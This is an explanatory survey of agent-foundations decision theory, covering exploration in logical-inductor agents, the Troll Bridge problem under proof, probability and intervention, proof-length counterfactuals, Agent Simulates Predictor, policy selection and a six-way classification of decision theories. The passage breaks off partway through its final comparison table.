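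Garrabrant describes the chicken rule as the counterpart of exploration for agents that act on proofs. The comparison makes exploration look slightly better than it is. The chicken rule works as a threat that the agent never has to carry out if PA is sound. The threat of exploration has no effect on the rich trader, so the agent has to actually explore, repeatedly.

The agent can't safely explore less as it learns by simply shrinking ε to zero on an easily computed schedule. On a sufficiently sparse set of days, the values of ε add up to a finite sum, so a trader can afford to hold the price of the $10 just above ε on all of those days. The agent then never explores on them, and the rich trader is safe again. To prevent this, the agent needs to explore infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. It can do so while the overall share of days on which it explores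 falls to zero.

Even rare exploration can be harmful. If an agent explores a particular act independently in one choice out of a thousand, then over a thousand choices it has a 63% chance of taking that act at least once. This hardly matters if the act is taking a $5 bill, but it matters a great deal if the act is irreversible. Garrabrant objects that an agent that makes many decisions could meet with disaster this way. Exploring with a density of zero only delays the harm, since the agent still takes every act infinitely often.

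Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. The agent can now take an act either because it expects the most from it or because the exploration clause fired, and the consequences may differ. For example, the exploration lines return an answer before the agent compares any expectations, so if a problem rewarded quick answers, explored acts would earn a bonus that chosen acts never get. The agent would learn what the $10 is worth when taken by exploration, and would wrongly expect the same from choosing it. One could dismiss this example as unfair in Fallenstein's sense, because the payoff depends on more than the act. But explored acts also differ in predictability, since a predictor no stronger than the agent can't foresee when the agent will explore. That difference is harder to dismiss because Newcomb's problem is about prediction.

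This difficulty also arises in value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience what each act is worth. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that in Newcomb-like problems such an agent can't converge to a policy unless the acts it chooses are optimal given that policy. One-boxing fails this condition if the predictor responds to the policy but doesn't foresee single departures from it, because taking both boxes once then gains an extra $1,000.

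### Beliefs that no outcome settles

Logical inductors are better suited to predicting another agent's move than to evaluating acts their own agent doesn't take. Levine suggests letting φ be the sentence that the opponent cooperates, so that a bounded agent can adjust its confidence in φ while it is still looking for proofs. The opponent's move then settles the bets on φ. No comparable event settles a bet about an act the agent doesn't take, which is a problem for attempts to train inductors on counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen describes one such scheme as a natural baseline, but expects that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

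Demski and colleagues take a different approach to the problem, in which an inductor-based agent chooses updatelessly. An inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so a choice based on its earliest beliefs would be close to arbitrary. To fix this, they propose starting with an inductor that is propositionally coherent every day and using a construction of Eisenstat's to make its changes of belief look like ordinary Bayesian updates. The agent must still have sensible beliefs about what would follow if it responded to an observation in a given way. They conjecture that further conditions would help, such as requiring that the expectations of two quantities add up to the expectation of their sum, and that confidence in a general law carry over to each of its instances.

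The condition on general laws is appealing because an agent could learn a law like "taking the $10 always pays 1" from experience, but the condition would not be enough by itself. If the agent is 99% sure of the law and thinks it has at most a 1% chance of taking the $10, every case in which it takes the $10 can still fall within the 1% where the law is false.

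## Troll Bridge under proof, probability and intervention

The chicken rule and exploration both keep an agent from dismissing an act merely because the agent is sure it won't take that act. In the Troll Bridge problem, either safeguard leads the agent to dismiss the better act. The fullest account is Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to get to the other side of a stream. It can wade, which pays 0, or cross a bridge, which pays 10. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic, and crossing then pays −10. For an agent that reasons in PA, the troll's test is whether PA is inconsistent:

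```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so crossing yields 10. The problem is also fair in Fallenstein's sense, because the agent affects its payoff only through its act.

### A proof that the bridge will explode

Let the agent be modal UDT, which here tries the payoffs in the order 10, 0, −10 and considers crossing before wading for each one. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument takes place inside PA:

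1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0. It never gets as far as −10, because PA proves that wading pays 0.
4. Either proof contradicts X about the payoff of crossing, so together they prove that the agent doesn't cross.
5. A false "if" part implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing pays 10. This is the first proof the agent looks for. PA can verify that the proof exists, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
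6. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Given step 1, then, crossing does lead to −10. So PA proves □X → X.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Since PA is sound, the agent finds no proof of a payoff above 0 for either act and no proof that crossing yields 0. It does find a proof that wading yields 0, so it wades.

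Demski applies Löb's theorem earlier, while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general, because the theorem requires PA to prove □P → P without extra assumptions. Applying the theorem to the whole conditional X, as above, avoids this problem.

This agent's choice to wade isn't surprising. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski finds it crazy that the agent is certain there would be an explosion if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure.

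The conditional "if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge" is true only because the agent doesn't cross, so it is a spurious counterfactual. The agent's chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because the rule applies only to acts that PA can prove the agent won't take. Here PA proves the weaker claim that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

An agent that searches for proofs in the stronger system PA+1, which includes the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove from U's code that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. Fallenstein's optimality theorem leads us to expect this. But a troll that tests the consistency of PA+1 stops this agent by the same argument, and the same problem recurs for each stronger system in the series.

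### Refusing to risk a millionth

An agent with probabilities could treat the bridge as a gamble. Demski gives it a distribution that respects logic, meaning that whatever PA proves has probability one and whatever PA refutes has probability zero. The agent conditions on each act, as in EDT, and has a chicken rule for acts of probability zero:

```
def A():
    if P(cross) == 0: return cross
    if P(wade)  == 0: return wade
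    if E[U | cross] > E[U | wade]: return cross
    return wade
```

The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. The proof is shorter than before:

1. Suppose that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed either because of the first line or because crossing had the higher expected payoff.
3. PA proves X, so the expected payoff given crossing is −10. Wading pays 0, so crossing did not have the higher expected payoff.
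4. The agent therefore crossed because of the first line, the troll blew up the bridge, and the payoff was −10.
5. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent is now certain of X, expects −10 from crossing, and wades. The size of the loss matters only in step 3, which requires that an explosion be worse than wading. If the loss were 0.000001 instead of 10, the same proof would work and the agent would still wade. But if we weigh a gain of 10 against a loss of 0.000001 in any ordinary way, the agent should cross unless it is more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion.

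The agent may be nearly certain that PA is consistent and still refuse. Suppose that its distribution gives probability zero only to what PA refutes. The first line then takes effect exactly if PA is inconsistent, so this troll behaves like the original one. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent, its beliefs are:

| | PA consistent | PA inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 0 | 0.01 |
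| Wades | 0.99 | 0 |

Conditioning on crossing keeps only the upper row, where PA is certainly inconsistent. Reducing the 1% to one in a billion doesn't change the result, because the row is rescaled to sum to one. Demski therefore regards the probabilistic version as more serious. The proof-based agent couldn't have crossed without a proof, but the probabilistic agent should be able to weigh the odds, so its refusal to cross looks like an outright mistake.

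### Intervening on the crossing

Intervening on the act doesn't change the probability p that PA is inconsistent, because walking over a bridge doesn't cause an inconsistency in arithmetic. The expected value of crossing is therefore 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p, which is 9.8 when p is 0.01. A CDT agent crosses whenever p is below one half, and since PA is consistent, it gets 10.

| How the agent supposes that it crosses | Value of crossing | Act |
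|---|---|---|
| Adds it as a premise in a proof | −10 | Wades |
| Conditions a probability distribution on it | −10 | Wades |
| Intervenes on the act | 10 − 20p | Crosses if p < ½ |

The verdict depends on the kind of supposition, not on whether the agent uses proofs. Demski similarly concludes that proof-based choice is essentially a version of EDT. Both methods add the act to what the agent knows and look at what follows, so both treat the act as if it were an observation. The proof-based agent avoids the bridge much as an EDT agent avoids smoking in the smoking lesion case, because the act would be a symptom of something bad. However, an EDT agent responds to any correlation in its beliefs, while a proof-based agent responds only to connections that PA can prove. In Troll Bridge, PA proves the connection, so the two methods agree.

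According to Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. "CDT" here covers any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, whether or not they follow physical causes. Under such a theory, the agent's estimate of the payoff from crossing can stay high even when PA proves X, so "PA proves X" doesn't imply "the agent won't cross for the expected payoff". The agent can cross because it expects 10, which isn't a dumb reason, so PA can no longer derive □X → X.

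Demski doesn't accept this as it stands, because he thinks one can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Eisenstat came to agree with him. Demski proposes keeping the two kinds of expectation equal in practice without computing one from the other. Suppose both expectations for crossing happen to be 10. If PA proved X, the conditional expectation would fall, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10 and the agent would still cross. The Löbian argument then fails, PA doesn't prove X, and the conditional expectation stays at 10.

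A troll could respond by punishing any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an EDT agent. Since EDT agents don't cross either, nobody could cross successfully, and wading would no longer look like a mistake. But he had not yet constructed a theory with the required property. Such a theory would have to explain why the two expectations agree whenever the agent actually acts.

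An agent that crosses the bridge and also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem has to hold the consistency of PA fixed but let the prediction vary with its act. Intervening on the act holds both fixed, while conditioning on it lets both vary. A graph for FDT could give the better payoff in both problems by including an arrow from the decision function to the prediction but none to PA's consistency. Leaving out the second arrow would still need a justification, since PA can prove a connection between the act and its own consistency just as it can between the act and the prediction.

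### The proof-length conjecture

The mathematics of Troll Bridge predates the story and began as a counterexample to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about which implications are genuine counterfactuals. He suggested that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ really would follow from φ. The idea suits the 5-and-10 problem, where the proofs of the true payoffs are very short. People at the workshop where he proposed the conjecture expected it to be false but had trouble finding a counterexample, and they nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

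Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with the same case that defeated the proof-length filter for spurious counterfactuals. A risky act yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while a safe act yields 5. Subtracting 5 from each payoff and then doubling gives the payoffs of Troll Bridge. Under the conjecture, 0 is the genuine consequence of the risky act. Eisenstat notes that even someone unsure what the risky act would yield should be surprised by a theory that assigns certainty to the less plausible answer.

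Eisenstat locates the error in a step that is "causally backwards". The proof assumes that the agent takes the risky act and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but the search causes the act, and in a causal graph an intervention on the act would cut the arrow between them. He adds that logic doesn't yet have a good counterpart to this operation.

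The example still works when the agent searches only for proofs of length up to n. The length of the proof that the risky act yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. With the limit in place, PA can also prove that the act yields 10, through a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it doesn't take the act. But this proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the risky act. The proof of the intuitively wrong answer is therefore much shorter.

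*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding the premise that PA is consistent. Together with the premise that the agent takes the risky act, this leads to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, but the proofs differ in length. A payoff of 10 follows from U's code in a few lines, whereas deriving a payoff of 0 seems to require a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The revised test therefore gives the intuitive answer here, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat refuted the revised conjecture too. *Counterfactual Induction* uses the same idea, building a variant of logical induction on proof lengths so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers. This requires generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

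### Learning by crossing

In Demski's version of Troll Bridge for agents that explore, the agent explores with a small probability in each round. Otherwise it applies the chicken rule and then compares expected payoffs. The troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by exploration, since crossing at random isn't crossing because it is a good idea. If the troll spared those crossings, the agent would presumably find out by trying the bridge that it is safe.

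Suppose PA proves X for some round and the agent crosses in that round. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, so either it was exploring or the chicken rule took effect. The bridge explodes in both cases, so PA again proves □X → X and therefore X. This version is less troubling than the first two, because the payoff now depends on why the agent crossed, which makes the problem unfair in Fallenstein's sense. Still, the agent would have received 10 if it had crossed without exploring.

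Demski also claims that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor eventually refuses to cross. It may cross for a long time, get 10 each time and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, but it stops when it finds the Löbian proof. He omits the derivation because it is more complicated than the others, so this claim has less support than the results for simpler agents.

One critic of the argument suggested checking what happens if a trader who wants the agent to cross starts with 90% of the market's money. Demski answered that if the market raises the price of a sentence to 1 as soon as it is proved, a proof that crossing is bad ruins this trader at once. He expected much the same result if prices only approach 1 quickly, but he saw that the difference might block the proof and agreed that it needed checking. The difference matters because, if prices only approach 1, "PA proves X" doesn't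 imply that the price of X is 1 on the day of the choice. Eisenstat's repair for the 5-and-10 problem required a price of 1 for everything already proved, so the condition that makes an inductor-based agent take the $10 also supports the Löbian argument against crossing the bridge.

*Passing Troll Bridge* instead weakens the market's response to proofs by limiting how many shares a trader can move at a time. A proof that the agent won't cross then doesn't immediately cancel the influence of a trader that pushes it to cross. As a result, PA can't show that a proof of X would keep the agent off the bridge, which the Löbian argument needs. The drawback is that the market may assign a low probability to something already proved. Demski finds such solutions interesting but worryingly unprincipled, because bringing the agent's beliefs closer to logic would make its decisions much worse.

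A plain reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can also fail to cross. If it initially assigns crossing a low value, it crosses only when exploring, and every such crossing ends in an explosion. But a learner that starts with a high enough value crosses from the beginning, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Demski therefore doesn't count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, in which the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs. The troll could make failure certain by also punishing agents that have no record of successful crossings, but then no agent could build up such a record, and learning to avoid the bridge would be sensible.

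### Whether the agent has made a mistake

Several readers thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. One restated it roughly as follows. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so it must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will explode. Demski accepted the paraphrase but compared the reasoning to a chess blunder. A player sees a move that exposes the queen but forces checkmate in four. The player rejects this winning move, reasoning that only poor players expose their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

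The reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of a bad day. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the only reason to call the move foolish is the bad play expected to follow it. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent reasons sanely, since it never takes risks. The probabilistic agent can take a calculated risk, so it has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish, let alone to be certain of it.

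Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditional is the right one for an observer to use. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use that expectation to decide whether to step onto it. Demski agreed. Some defenders of proof-based choice reject the distinction and hold that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, a claim Demski considers the crux of the dispute. One-boxers can't object to this just because the control isn't causal, since they say something similar about the prediction. But they can point out that the predictor runs the agent's code, whereas the consistency of PA doesn't depend on any agent's code.

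Another objection concerns the last line of the agent's program, which sets what the agent does when its search fails. If the default is to cross, then crossing no longer shows that PA is inconsistent. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default act, and that the troll could in any case blow up the bridge when the agent acts by default. He hadn't checked that variant in detail. The default makes no difference for an agent that searches through all the payoffs, because PA proves that wading pays 0 and the search always ends there or earlier. The commenter who raised the objection accepted this after Demski went through a general version of the search. The rule for breaking ties makes no difference in the probabilistic version either, because the two acts have different expected payoffs once PA proves X.

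One reader doubted whether Löb's theorem applies to an agent with limited time. If □ means "provable in PA", such an agent may cross before it finds the proof of X. If □ means "found by the agent's own search", then only finitely many sentences count as provable, and the ordinary theorem doesn't apply. Demski chose the second reading and pointed to Critch's version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. He granted that this requires extra assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof. An agent that searches too briefly may therefore cross and get 10, while one that searches longer wades and gets 0.

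This suggests that an EDT agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, as another commenter proposed. Demski objected that the agent would need a rule for when to stop, which ordinary EDT doesn't supply. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are least reliable. Going back to its earlier beliefs after finding the proof doesn't clearly help either. If the agent goes back unchanged, it will find the proof again, and if it remembers to avoid that line of thought, it may be able to work out why.

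## Predictors no stronger than the agent

In Troll Bridge, an agent that stops thinking early can do better than one that thinks longer. The same can happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has no more computing power than the agent. The universe program U excludes this case because it runs the agent's code. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) notes that predicting an agent might require as much computation as the agent uses, though a predictor with slightly more computing power can do it. A predictor with less has to find a shortcut, and the agent may work out the prediction before it acts.

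### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

Garrabrant describes a Newcomb-like problem in which the predictor knows exactly what the agent knows. The agent uses a logical inductor, explores occasionally, and takes either 5 or 10 each day. Let p be the market's price that day for "the agent takes the 5". Apart from a constant factor, the payoff is the number taken plus 100 × p. Taking the 5 corresponds to one-boxing, since taking the 5 when p is near 1 yields about 105, while taking the 10 when p is near 0 yields about 10.

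The agent nevertheless settles on the 10. The market can't foresee when the agent will explore, so p is the same whichever number the agent takes that day. If it explores the less favoured act 1% of the time, the payoffs are:

| | Takes the 5 | Takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the 5 (p = 0.99) | 104 | 109 |
| Usually takes the 10 (p = 0.01) | 6 | 11 |

The 10 pays 5 more in both rows, so the agent learns to take it, p falls, and the agent ends up with about 11 a day when it could have had about 104. The agent follows EDT, but conditioning on the act now gives the same ranking as intervening on it. A predictor that could foresee exploration would reverse the ranking, because an explored 5 would pay 105 and an explored 10 would pay 10.

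The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the opponent fails to predict the agent's occasional random defections, so they earn a high reward. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect defection.

The problem, according to Demski's *Predictable Exploration*, is that exploration only shows the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. One commenter adds that exploration and the chicken rule both cut as many logical links between the agent and its predictors as they can. This is useful against an enemy but harmful with a partner who would cooperate if it could predict the agent's action.

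An easily predicted exploration schedule doesn't solve the problem. If the agent's own market can predict the schedule, its conditional prices for the other acts are unreliable again. An agent that predictably cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma also invites defection, so it would learn to defect. Demski suggests exploring over policies instead, for example one that cooperates with slightly higher probability than the agent expects from its opponent. This gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, but a shrewd opponent could defect selectively to teach the agent a more generous policy. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which studies agents that keep testing hypotheses about how to get high rewards, proves a folk theorem for the strategies these agents can converge to when they play each other. Folk theorems typically allow a wide range of outcomes, so learning alone needn't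 lead to cooperation.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent works out the prediction and assigns it probability one, so conditioning on an act can't change that probability. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction is. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

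A comment on *Predictable Exploration* gives a version for proof-based agents. The predictor spends time T1 searching in PA+1 for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and fills the large box only if it finds one. The agent reasons in the weaker system PA but searches for a much longer time T2, looking for proofs of the best outcome first.

1. Suppose that the predictor finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and so fills the box.
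2. The agent has time to trace the predictor's search, so it can prove that the box is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000.
3. This is the best outcome on its list, so it two-boxes.
4. The predictor has then proved a falsehood. But PA+1 proves only truths, so the predictor finds no such proof and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent can prove this too, so it two-boxes and gets $1,000.

The agent does better in a related case. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* pairs a predictor that reasons in PA without a time limit with an agent that searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound. It also proves that the agent always halts, and therefore that PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its run. The agent can then prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor predicts this, so it one-boxes and gets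 the million. If the two swap proof systems and limits, the agent two-boxes and the box is empty. The swap changes both the strength of the axioms and the time available, so the two results don't show which matters more.

A commenter observed that in the losing case the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, which might justify two-boxing. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing yields nothing but can't prove that it yields the million. If the agent could prove both statements, or neither, it would at least treat the two possibilities the same.

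The same problem arises in a bargaining game without boxes. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human, who knows only that the program is a very good predictor, writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, says in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* that he came up with the game, and he believes that Drescher distilled ASP from it.

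### Why a shorter proof search is not enough

An agent that searched for proofs for a time T0 much shorter than T1 would win the million in ASP. It could prove that if it one-boxes, a trace of its short run is a proof that it does, short enough for the predictor to find. It needn't know whether PA+1 is sound, only that the predictor will find the proof. But an agent that always stops this early will do badly on problems that reward longer thought, so it needs a way to tell when to stop.

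In ASP, such an agent would have to reason roughly as follows: "If I one-box now, the predictor can prove it and I get the million. If I think for longer, it can't, and I get at most $1,000." According to the comment on *Predictable Exploration*, the agent must decide early enough to be able to prove that the predictor can still prove what it will do. It must also decide late enough to have checked that the predictor proves nothing false in its allotted time, since otherwise it can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. An agent that reasons in PA can't simply assume that PA+1 is sound. The comment concludes from the bounded version of Löb's theorem that the agent is very unlikely to be able to meet both conditions.

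### Choosing a policy from early prices

A logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor without proving that the predictor is sound, even if the predictor uses stronger axioms. This makes it more plausible that there is a suitable moment to decide. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent choose a policy from the market's prices on an early day f(n), then run the market to day n and follow the policy:

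```
def A(n):
    early  = market prices on day f(n)      # f(n) much smaller than n
    policy = the policy that early prices rate highest,
             or occasionally a pseudorandom one
    late   = market prices on day n
    return policy(late)
```

In the inductor form of ASP, the predictor can run the market only up to some day g(n) before day n. Suppose it fills the box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can simulate the agent's choice of policy, including any exploration. The agent's early prices don't yet contain the prediction, so they can reflect that full boxes tend to follow one-boxing policies. The agent therefore chooses a policy that predictably one-boxes. With the 95% threshold, it can do slightly better by two-boxing just under 5% of the time, for an average of about $1,000,050. If the amount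 in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent one-boxes every time.

The agent must choose a policy at this point, because if it chose a single act from early prices, it couldn't use what it learns later. Suppose two-boxing earns a large bonus on days when some hard-to-compute digit is a 7. The best policy is to look up the digit in the late prices and two-box only on those days. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tries to get a similar result without policies, by separating what the agent knows about the bonus from what it knows about the prediction, but its author later reported that the theorem doesn't hold as stated.

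The main drawback of policy selection is that it requires a choice of f. If f grows too fast, the early market's prices already reflect the prediction, and the agent two-boxes. If f grows too slowly, the agent relies on poor beliefs for a very long time. With f(n) = log₂ n, for example, an agent choosing on day one million would use the prices of day 20, when an inductor's prices may still be almost arbitrary. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f. Policy selection also doesn't help in Troll Bridge, because f(n) keeps growing and the early market's prices eventually reflect the Löbian proof.

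Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier market could choose how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that this only moves the difficulty, because the earliest market would still decide using its own crude beliefs. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because a market that is "too early" has by definition learned too little, and one that is too late has learned too much.

One of Demski's examples shows that the right f can also depend on how the problem is formalized. A creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If the early market is still uncertain whether the agent exists, planting looks best by the market's estimates, just as one-boxing does in ASP. But if the formal problem includes axioms or sense data that imply from the start that the agent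 exists, those estimates give no reason to plant. The example leaves open which formalization is right.

Demski draws a broader conclusion about supposition. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see what each of them gets. An agent inside the problem can't do this, but it can approximate the comparison by reasoning from an earlier state in which it knew less. Each earlier state gives a different account of what depends on the agent's choice, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* holds that none is uniquely correct.

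### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Making the predictor much stronger restores the reward for taking the 5 in Garrabrant's problem, but the agent can still lose by knowing one thing the predictor doesn't. The underlying problem is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100.

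An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The agent in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* chooses the output that does best across all the places where its program receives the same input. The logical version of the problem replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. An agent that has calculated the digit would have to decide as if it hadn't.

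Garrabrant builds a version for inductors. On each day there is a random bit b, which the agent knows and the predictor doesn't. If b is 0, the agent gets only the number it takes. If b is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 when b is 0. Against a perfectly accurate predictor, the possible policies pay:

| When b is 0 | When b is 1 | Payoff if b is 0 | Payoff if b is 1 | Average |
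|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 | Take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 | Take 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take 5 | Take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 10 | Take 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy takes the 5 only when b is 0, but an agent that already knows b has no reason to follow that policy. If b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect the agent's payoff, so the agent takes the 10. If b is 1, the agent can't affect what it would have done had b been 0, so it also takes the 10. It therefore averages 10 instead of 57.5. Exploration doesn't cause this loss this time, because the predictor can foresee it.

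Garrabrant answers the charge that the example is contrived by comparing it to keeping a secret. People who don't have a secret may behave guardedly anyway, even if it hurts them socially, so that guarded behaviour wouldn't give them away if they did have one. Poker players similarly play so as not to reveal their hands. The example also raises a theoretical worry, because an agent that hasn't yet learned b, but knows that it will take the 10 either way, would prefer to become one that follows a different decision theory.

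A Bayesian agent can avoid the loss by returning to its prior. Its later beliefs are that prior conditioned on what it has observed, so the prior already includes an estimate of how well each policy would do for each value of b. An inductor's later prices aren't its early prices conditioned on observations, because they also depend on which traders have made or lost money since. Its earliest prices may not be a sensible guide to how the agent should respond to later discoveries. Choosing a policy from the prices on day f(n) is a substitute for using a prior, and it works in counterfactual mugging as long as the coin is too hard for the early market to compute. Including easier coins requires a slower-growing f, so the agent has worse beliefs when it chooses its policy.

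### Whether a weak predictor is a fair test

ASP fails Fallenstein's test of fairness because the payoff depends on more than the act. In the version with proofs, the program "return 1" gets the million, but a program that one-boxes only after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow may find the box empty. Chris Leong raised this concern in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. Slepnev replied that he had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems and that ASP belongs to none of them. Wei Dai saw little use in excluding it, since agents will meet such problems whether or not anyone calls them fair. Another reply imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the predictor is an inductor that knows how the earlier ones turned out. Such a predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy would affect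 the payoff.

Vanessa Kosoy and Demski discussed this question in the comments on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*. Kosoy, who thinks that decision theories should explain how an agent learns its model of the world, distinguished two kinds of weak predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can learn that one-boxing for long enough makes the predictor fill the box, so it one-boxes. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent two-boxes, but Kosoy was never convinced that this is a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was just the line "return DEFECT" with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." She was half serious, because if a predictor can be arbitrarily weak, nothing distinguishes it from a program that ignores the agent.

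Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter, but not that learning from past choices is enough to handle the others. An agent might care so little about the future that the extra $1,000 today outweighs the million it would lose at the next encounter. Kosoy answered that this agent is right to two-box, given what it wants. Demski then supposed that the predictor, an inductor with access to the agent's source code, has time to think before the first round. An agent disposed to one-box would then get more in that round, so neither impatience nor expecting never to meet another predictor can justify two-boxing.

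Kosoy objected that an agent with much more computing power could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so one can't assume the predictor will be right. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to. Kosoy's other objection is harder to answer. The agent must have learned that the predictor is reliable on the first round, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and if so, it will also have learned that one-boxing leads to full boxes.

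Demski answered that the agent could learn this while thinking. It might begin by practising on smaller problems in which programs read each other's code, treating each one as a separate game. It could then notice that some decisions lead to better outcomes when made early, commit to one-boxing while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and go on refining its beliefs afterwards. If it noticed too late, two-boxing would probably be its best remaining option.

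Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described a version that fits her own approach. In each round the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate it, which works only if the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor has. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. If the agent can't exploit the predictor, mutual cooperation is the best result available, and the agent converges to it. The agent now chooses how long to calculate and can observe the effects of that choice, which answers much of Leong's worry about a payoff that depends on the algorithm.

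## Causal graphs and the choice of what to intervene on

Whoever draws the arrows in a causal graph decides, before calculating anything, what else would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. This determines how far a prediction depends on the agent. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) finds that EDT, CDT and timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, use the same expected-utility calculation and differ only in how they treat the graph beforehand. EDT leaves it unchanged, CDT cuts the arrows into the decision, and timeless decision theory adds a node for the agent's computation above the decision and treats that node as what the agent decides.

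### Six theories from one kind of graph

MacDermott and colleagues turn this into a classification. A mechanised graph gives each variable an extra node, which fixes the variable's probability distribution given the other nodes with arrows into it. For the decision D, this extra node is the agent's decision rule R. An updateful theory evaluates D and conditions on the observation O, while an updateless theory evaluates R and doesn't condition on O.

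The arrows can also have two meanings. In a physical graph, they show what would follow from changing one physical thing. In a logical-causal graph, changing the output of an algorithm changes it everywhere the algorithm runs. This gives six theories:

- EDT maximises E[V | D = d, O = o].
- CDT maximises E[V | do(D = d), O = o] in a physical graph.
- Updateful FDT uses CDT's formula in a logical-causal graph.
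- Updateless EDT maximises E[V | R = r].
- Updateless CDT maximises E[V | do(R = r)] in a physical graph.
- FDT uses updateless CDT's formula in a logical-causal graph.

MacDermott and colleagues apply all six to Newcomb's problem and to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the agent's opponent has the same source code as the agent:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
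| EDT | One-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | Cooperate |
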